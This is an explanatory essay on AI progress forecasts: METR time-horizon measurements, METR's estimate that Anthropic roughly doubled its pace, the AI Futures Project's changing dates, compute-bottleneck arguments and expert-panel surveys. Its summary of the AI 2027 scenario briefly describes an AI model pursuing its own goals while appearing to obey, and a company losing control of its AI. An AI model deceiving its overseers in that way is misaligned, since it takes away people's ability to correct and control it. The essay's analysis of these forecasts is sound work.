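Most of METR's critics complain that its tasks are unlike real work. The tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and the agent doesn't have to deal with colleagues or changing circumstances. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messiest tasks were tidier than most office work, though, so the result is only limited evidence about how models would improve at real jobs.

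METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same pattern in other areas, including self-driving cars and computer use. The data were noisy, but together they pointed to a similar trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses the chart's weaknesses, and its author's reply to readers disputes this wider evidence too. The reply says that many of these benchmarks have the same faults as METR's, including guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them. If the benchmarks share a bias, they could show similar trends and still all be wrong.

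Records of how AI performs inside companies avoid some of these problems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to AI. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's chart to the same models using their ECI scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

Some of this gap probably comes from differences in whose working time is measured. METR tried its method on changes to its own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR's horizons use the times of people new to the task, so if OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own experienced staff would take, a gap of 5 to 18 times would be expected even if the AI performed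 equally well.

The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that can't be done. If more than one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no AI can reach 80% at any task length. The objections Naam discusses include impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic is ahead of both companies.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only 18 months, whereas slower growth would make the error in every long-range extrapolation larger each year.

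OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks are harder to reconcile with slow growth. Between March and October, the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, an increase of 1.05 in log-odds. With a β of 0.86, that means the 50% horizon grew 3.4-fold in seven months, or doubled about every four months, close to METR's rate. Staff may have changed what they ask for as the agents improved, so this estimate is rough. It suggests that AI's time horizon is much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, but isn't necessarily growing more slowly, at least where people accept a 50% success rate.

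### Time horizons and jobs

METR lists three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in every job. The human completion times come from people with little background, comparable to new employees or freelancers, while most workers know their employer's systems and customers. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests scored it.

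Reliability is a further obstacle. An employer can't hand work to an agent that fails half the time unless someone checks the results, and checking a week of work may take hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the estimate.

The time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of exposure than of displacement, and it covers only one kind of work.

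## Scenarios and models in which AI speeds up AI research

Companies increasingly use AI to develop AI. If AI does part of the research, better models arrive sooner and can then do more of it. Forecasts that extend trends from years when people did nearly all the work leave out most of this feedback, so the dates they give may be too late. Some forecasters expect the feedback to become strong enough for AI to far surpass people within a year or two, which they call an intelligence explosion.

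Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model does more research work. This work increases the total research effort, unless researchers run short of computers for experiments. More effort produces a more capable model. If any stage is too weak, the feedback fades.

### Returns to research effort

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Let S be the quality of the software, so that S = 2 means developers need half as much compute for the same result, and let R be all the research done so far. Then

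S = R^r

where r is the return to research effort. Each time R doubles, S doubles r times. Better software also lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so the speed of research is proportional to S. It follows that S grows at the rate

g = c × S^(1 − 1/r)

where c is a constant. The table shows how long each doubling of S takes if the first takes six months.

| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
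|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 15 months |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| r = 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. When r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20.5 months, so the model must fail before then. One reason it would fail is that a company has to train a new AI system before it benefits from a better algorithm, and training takes time.

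Nobody knows what r would be if AI did all the research, because that has never happened. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

### Researchers' output and the pace of progress

News reports often give a single "speed-up" figure without specifying what has sped up. If AI lets researchers get 1.7 times as much done, AI progress becomes much less than 1.7 times as fast.

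Researchers also need computers for experiments. If labour and research compute are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of labour, or by a factor of √1.7 = 1.3. And software is only one source of progress, because companies also train on more compute each year. With the growth rates used earlier (4.5-fold a year for training compute and sixfold for algorithms), the pace changes by

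(ln 4.5 + 1.3 × ln 6) / (ln 4.5 + ln 6) = 1.17

A 70% increase in output speeds up overall progress by about 17%. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires software progress to be 2.3 times as fast, which takes about five times as much labour.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and finds that a doubled pace corresponds to a fourfold to ninefold increase in labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster. The estimate is very rough, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, which would help much more than hiring ten times as many people.

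Researchers' output is hard to measure, too. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies more than a doubling of researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to build the next. Its AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligent by December. One of the later models pursues its own goals while appearing to obey. In one of the story's two endings, the company races on and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down.

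The forecasters, who now work as the AI Futures Project, wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started again. They wanted to make predictions concrete enough to check. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028. Many readers misread 2027 as the date when the forecasters expected AGI.

The story was based on a timelines model that extended the trend in METR's time horizons until AI could replace programmers. The model gave a lot of weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that 3.65. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

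In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the forecasters had assumed this curve rather than found it in the data. The curve reaches an infinite horizon in under four years wherever it starts. If today's AI had a horizon a thousand times shorter, an ordinary exponential would need ten more doublings, or 45 more months, to reach a given horizon. The faster curve would still reach infinity within 45 months, so the measured horizon hardly affects the forecast.

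The forecasters replied with three reasons to expect acceleration. Horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024, faster than the long-run trend. They expected AI to start speeding up research before it could replace programmers. They also thought that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. Kokotajlo added that the story's dates didn't come from METR's chart, because the story was almost finished before METR published it.

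These are good reasons to think the curve will bend upwards at some point. An AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, and an ordinary exponential never becomes infinite. But these reasons don't show when the bend begins, and the forecast date depends heavily on that. METR's data couldn't show it either, since several kinds of curve fitted equally well. By August 2026 the forecasters themselves counted disagreement about the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons.

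### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the old calculation. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Their new milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

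Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited METR's new measurements and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
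|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relied less on time horizons. The forecasters added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The speedup minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

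The calculation is simple, but estimates of the starting speed-up differ widely. A METR study measured speed-ups by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average factor of 4. Starting from 1.1 moves the date to about October 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

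All three forecasters gave wide ranges in August. Eli Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which is so wide that it would be hard to prove wrong.

### Scoring the scenario

The AI Futures Project has also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided actual progress on each measure by predicted progress. Overall, AI was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, but most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the forecasters put it at 70% to 90%.

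In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace it would take 26 months, until about May 2027, and at 70% it would take 33 months, until about January 2028. That would be a small error for such a detailed forecast, but the calculation assumes a constant pace, which is a poor assumption for a scenario whose main prediction is acceleration. The scenario's hardest predictions were also about events after 2025.

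The overall scores also depend on how the forecasters combine the results for individual predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% in February, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. The forecasters graded their own work, although they published the comparisons and preferred the less flattering method.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders had to guess how much AI was speeding up research inside companies until Anthropic let METR examine its data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for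 the work.

METR mainly measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which combines many benchmark scores into one. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
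| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case Anthropic's scores reflect progress more accurately.

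Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that hard to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos combined with a pace 1.63 times as fast as before. If both occurred, part of the 1.9-fold speedup is a gain that Anthropic may not be able to repeat.

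METR's overall conclusion rests mostly on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

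The redactions don't suggest that Anthropic was hiding slower progress. A company about to sell shares might want to look fast, but a finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was awkward for its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September he had publicly urged the industry to slow down.

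### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster AI progress alone doesn't show that there is a feedback loop. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from training reasoning models as OpenAI did in 2024. Nobody gave coding agents the credit for OpenAI's speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet.

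METR presumably considered this, since it had seen Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so readers can't weigh them against the public argument. The next year should help settle the question, because Anthropic's pace should keep rising if the loop is strong and stay near its present level if nostalgebraist is right.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that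 the models posed little risk of catastrophe.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR published its figures, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. METR's figures imply roughly the same, since 80% of a rise of 0.9 is 0.72, or 1.72 times the speed. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI provides that much acceleration five months later.

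All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

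They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Predicted date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |

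The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most use data from one company, and the two earliest rely on METR's assessment. If METR's estimate is too high, several dates are too early.

The forecasters' own models had not expected anything like this. The most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Either the models were badly wrong about the loop or the estimate of 1.7 is too high, and a forecaster should consider both. Suppose that METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who had given it a 4% chance should then raise this to 20%:

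(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2

The forecasters went much further, so they must have had little confidence in their earlier model or great confidence in METR's private evidence. In December 2025 they had lowered their assumption about how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding, which now looks like a mistake. Other specialists made a similar mistake. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

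### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published figures on how well its agents do research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, 79% of checks on training runs, and only 25% of programming tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

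These figures suggest a smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. If agents took over 46% of a researcher's work, the researcher could do 1 / 0.54 = 1.85 times as much. By the calculation above, this would speed up progress by about 20%, not 70%. The comparison is crude, because agents can also run experiments that nobody would have had time for, and Anthropic's agents may be better. But if agents fail at three-quarters of an important kind of programming, people still have to do much of it themselves.

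In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for SAR, and easier to meet because the system would still work under human supervision. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably rise less than its measures of agents' work, because research has many bottlenecks.

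### The case for a slower loop

Ege Erdil, who in 2023 thought explosive economic growth this century was about as likely as not, expects automation to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation and a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An explosion in 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against Erdil's forecast.

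The main argument for a slow feedback loop is that AI researchers would lack the computing power to test their ideas. A new training method is worth little until someone tests it, and tests can be expensive because many methods work differently at large scale. If a company added a million AI researchers but no chips, many of their ideas would wait a long time to be tested.

In economists' models of bottlenecks, limited compute can restrict how much extra labour speeds up software progress. If labour and research compute start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, even unlimited labour with fixed compute could only double the rate of software progress. An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times requires software progress to be 2.3 times as fast, which is impossible under these assumptions. If METR is right, this strong form of the bottleneck argument is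 wrong, as Davidson also concludes.

A weaker form of the argument that compute limits progress still holds. With an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited labour could make software progress five times as fast and overall progress 3.2 times as fast. Anthropic could then have doubled its pace, as METR thinks it has, and still face a limit not far above its present speed. Davidson always thought a shortage of compute would most likely slow progress later, and so takes METR's findings as strong evidence for early automation but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

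METR's view is more worrying. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis as well.

Sceptics can also point out that the AECI measures well-specified tasks, while much of research is deciding which task to do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR had also found AI's designs for new tests useless. Yet in the runs of the AI Futures Project's full model that match METR's estimate, AI typically has the research judgment of a median human researcher by September 2026. If AI's judgment is worse than that, the February 2027 date is too early.

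In 2026, many people who follow AI closely moved their forecast dates earlier. In May, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Patel had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. But checking a proof by computer takes little processing power, whereas testing an idea in AI research may take thousands of chips.

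A deliberate slowdown would change all these dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 assume that companies go nearly as fast as they can. Its forecasters oppose this pace because they don't expect companies to be able to control such an AI by then. They call for a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. If companies did pause and SAR arrived in 2032, the forecast for 2027 would be neither right nor wrong, because its assumption would not have held.

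## Expert panels and yearly surveys since 2025

The AI Digest's yearly survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public began shortly before or during 2025. Both include questions about the next year or two as well as the distant future. Many of the short-range questions already have answers, but nobody can score the forecasts for 2027 yet.

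### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who took the AI Digest's survey were volunteers, most of whom found it through X or the publication's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. Nine in ten respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2040, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

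| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while people were still answering. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, so AI passed their median a year early. The 40% in the table also reflects the much higher forecasts of people who knew about o3.

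SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which respondents predicted too high a score. Some reasoned that AI companies tune their models for this test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the S-curve. Both points seem right, but Epoch AI is unsure why the score stopped at 81%, since 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model. Companies published their high scores on Cybench, although several respondents had expected them not to, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

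Outside the benchmarks, respondents' two worst forecasts were about biological risk and revenue. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar threats to "high". A model could qualify for that rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving real help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents considered the first and correctly judged it unlikely, but they didn't expect a model to qualify the second way, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done.

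In both cases, respondents underestimated how much other people could get out of the models. The benchmarks in the survey measured what models could do without users such as a student with one biology course or a company paying for a coding assistant. Respondents also had less data to extrapolate from than they did for test scores, but that can't fully explain the underestimate of revenue, because the survey gave them a starting figure.

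Respondents underestimated how quickly customers would take up AI, but they overestimated how much the public would worry about it. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, because they thought job losses and safety concerns would alarm people within the year. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone who thinks the tests have little to do with real work can expect scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away. One year of benchmark results is therefore weak evidence about which group is right about HLMI. The AI Digest has run a similar survey for 2026, which will resolve at the end of the year.

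### Who sits on the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It chose the experts for their standing in their fields, so they are less self-selected than the AI Digest's readers, although experts could decline the invitation.

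Each monthly wave has a theme, such as robotics or security. For a typical question, panelists estimate a quantity at several dates, giving a median for each date and higher and lower values to show how unsure they are. They also explain their reasoning, and their explanations in the first three waves totaled 1.7 million words.

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Their professions explain very little of the disagreement. The institute compared the four kinds of expert in pairs on every question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists and company staff made similar forecasts, although economists have a reputation for doubting AI and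 company staff for believing in it.

The experts and the public differed more. The public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

### Forecasts overtaken within months

Actual results had passed several of the panel's forecasts for 2026 before the year was half over. The table includes the forecasts of Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and later published a comparison of forecasters.

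| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | experts 14% | 23% | at least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
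| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | about 4% | not stated | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $225 billion for all leading companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was on FrontierMath. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have almost solved the benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI came within three points of that in 2026. From the end of 2025 to September 2026, the best score rose by 3.1 in log-odds, about four times its gain in 2025 after o3.

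LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on the hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

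Those percentages are based on very few problems. One reader of the institute's report noted that the hard set had 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier leaders had each solved a different one, so AI systems had already solved three in total. If Todd's figure refers to a set of the same size, 53% is eight problems, only three more than GPT-5.2 solved. The experts were still wrong, but the jump from one problem to five exaggerates how much the models had improved.

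The forecasts for METR's time horizon show where this sort of error can come from. When the April 2026 wave opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, it had to double about every 216 days, which is close to METR's trend since 2019. But horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, and extending that faster trend gives 5.8 hours. Todd's forecast of 6 hours was close to this and still looked about right in October.

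METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, three days before the survey wave closed, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast for the whole year and close to the medians of the experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports when each group expected an 80% horizon of eight hours, with a median of 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for the 50% horizon, it will grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months.

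The panel's forecasts for AI-assisted work were less wrong. About 4% of work was already AI-assisted in November 2024, so most panelists in effect predicted no growth in a year when the share grew by nearly 40%. Their forecasts for later years look more reasonable. The median expert expected 18% of American working hours to be AI-assisted by 2030, which would require growth of about 26% a year from the 5.7% reached in 2025.

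The superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, as the AI Digest's respondents had a year earlier. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which describes very fast progress, put its leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected for such underestimates by forecasting $225 billion.

### A median of 2050 for AGI

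In the same wave as those time horizon forecasts, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. It seems odd that people whose end-of-year forecasts were nearly overtaken within weeks would expect AGI to take another 24 years, but the question they were asked partly explains this.

Under the panel's definition, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

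- It outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Because the definition covers every occupation, the date of AGI depends on the one that AI masters last. An AI that met the standard in programming, accounting and mathematics but not in psychotherapy or diplomacy would not be AGI. Benchmarks and time horizons are mostly based on tasks that a computer can score, which AI tends to master first. An expert could therefore greatly underestimate progress on FrontierMath and still be right that AI will take decades to master some professions.

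The date is also conditional on AGI existing before 2100. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming that it did so before 2100. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If the medians were one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% only in about 2057. Comparing the panel's 2050 with an unconditional median from another survey therefore makes the panel look more optimistic than it was.

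Under a third condition, AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panelists agree that it has. A panelist who thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should therefore forecast a later date than the one on which they expect AI to meet the definition.

These points only partly excuse the experts. The AGI date depends on how quickly AI improves at the hardest work, and the panel had just underestimated how quickly it improved at several easier kinds. Forecasters whose errors all go in one direction have a reason to move their long-range dates too. The experts answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved famous open problems in mathematics that autumn, so some of them may give a different date now.

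### Asking what other panelists will say

The AGI date is hard to reconcile with a figure from the panel's first report. In that report, experts gave an average 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Yet the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), nine years later. The two answers aren't contradictory, because people could call AI progress rapid even if AI didn't meet the definition of AGI.

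It turned out that the 23% was not a probability. Panelists had been asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario matched reality best. A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed this in November 2025. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal separates three questions that the report had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
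- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The institute asked the third, described it in a footnote as the second, and reported the answer as if it had asked the first.

These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Take a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected percentage is

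0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36

so the right answer is 36%, although the panelist's probability is 23%. The scoring rule matters as well. The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards reporting the average. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the result in the more likely case.

By the same calculation in reverse, a panelist who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. This would remove the conflict with the AGI date, but probably few panelists did the arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably answered the first question and others the third, so nobody can say what the average means.

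The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. Its researchers want to score the panel's accuracy, and a vote gives a definite result even though people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, added that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that asking them about everyone else's answers is more useful. He also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.

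titotal accepted that last point but not the second. If someone predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid", they may think rapid progress is an even bet, or they may think that the panel's members will answer more or less at random. The answer is the same in both cases. titotal's solution is to ask people directly what they believe, and then to ask separate questions about the panel that can be scored. This would make a long survey longer, but the direct question is the one most readers want answered.

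### Importance, daily life and electricity

The panel's broadest question uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (the "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists estimate how likely AI is to reach each level by 2040.

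In spring 2026 the experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%. Among people who had also answered in summer 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "decade" to "century". These revisions were modest, given that results over the intervening nine months had beaten most forecasts. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Nobody can resolve the question objectively, so it may never be clear which answers were right.

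Other forecasts are easier to check. In 2025 the median expert expected the share of American adults who use AI every day for company or emotional support to rise from 6% to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. Experts also expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, while the public expected 12%.

The median expert predicted that AI would use 7% of America's electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Experts also expected the worldwide capacity of very large data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108. On this question the superforecasters and the public gave almost the same answers as the experts, perhaps because companies announce construction plans years in advance.

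The panel was also asked whether AI will make people better or worse at certain things over the next 20 years.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
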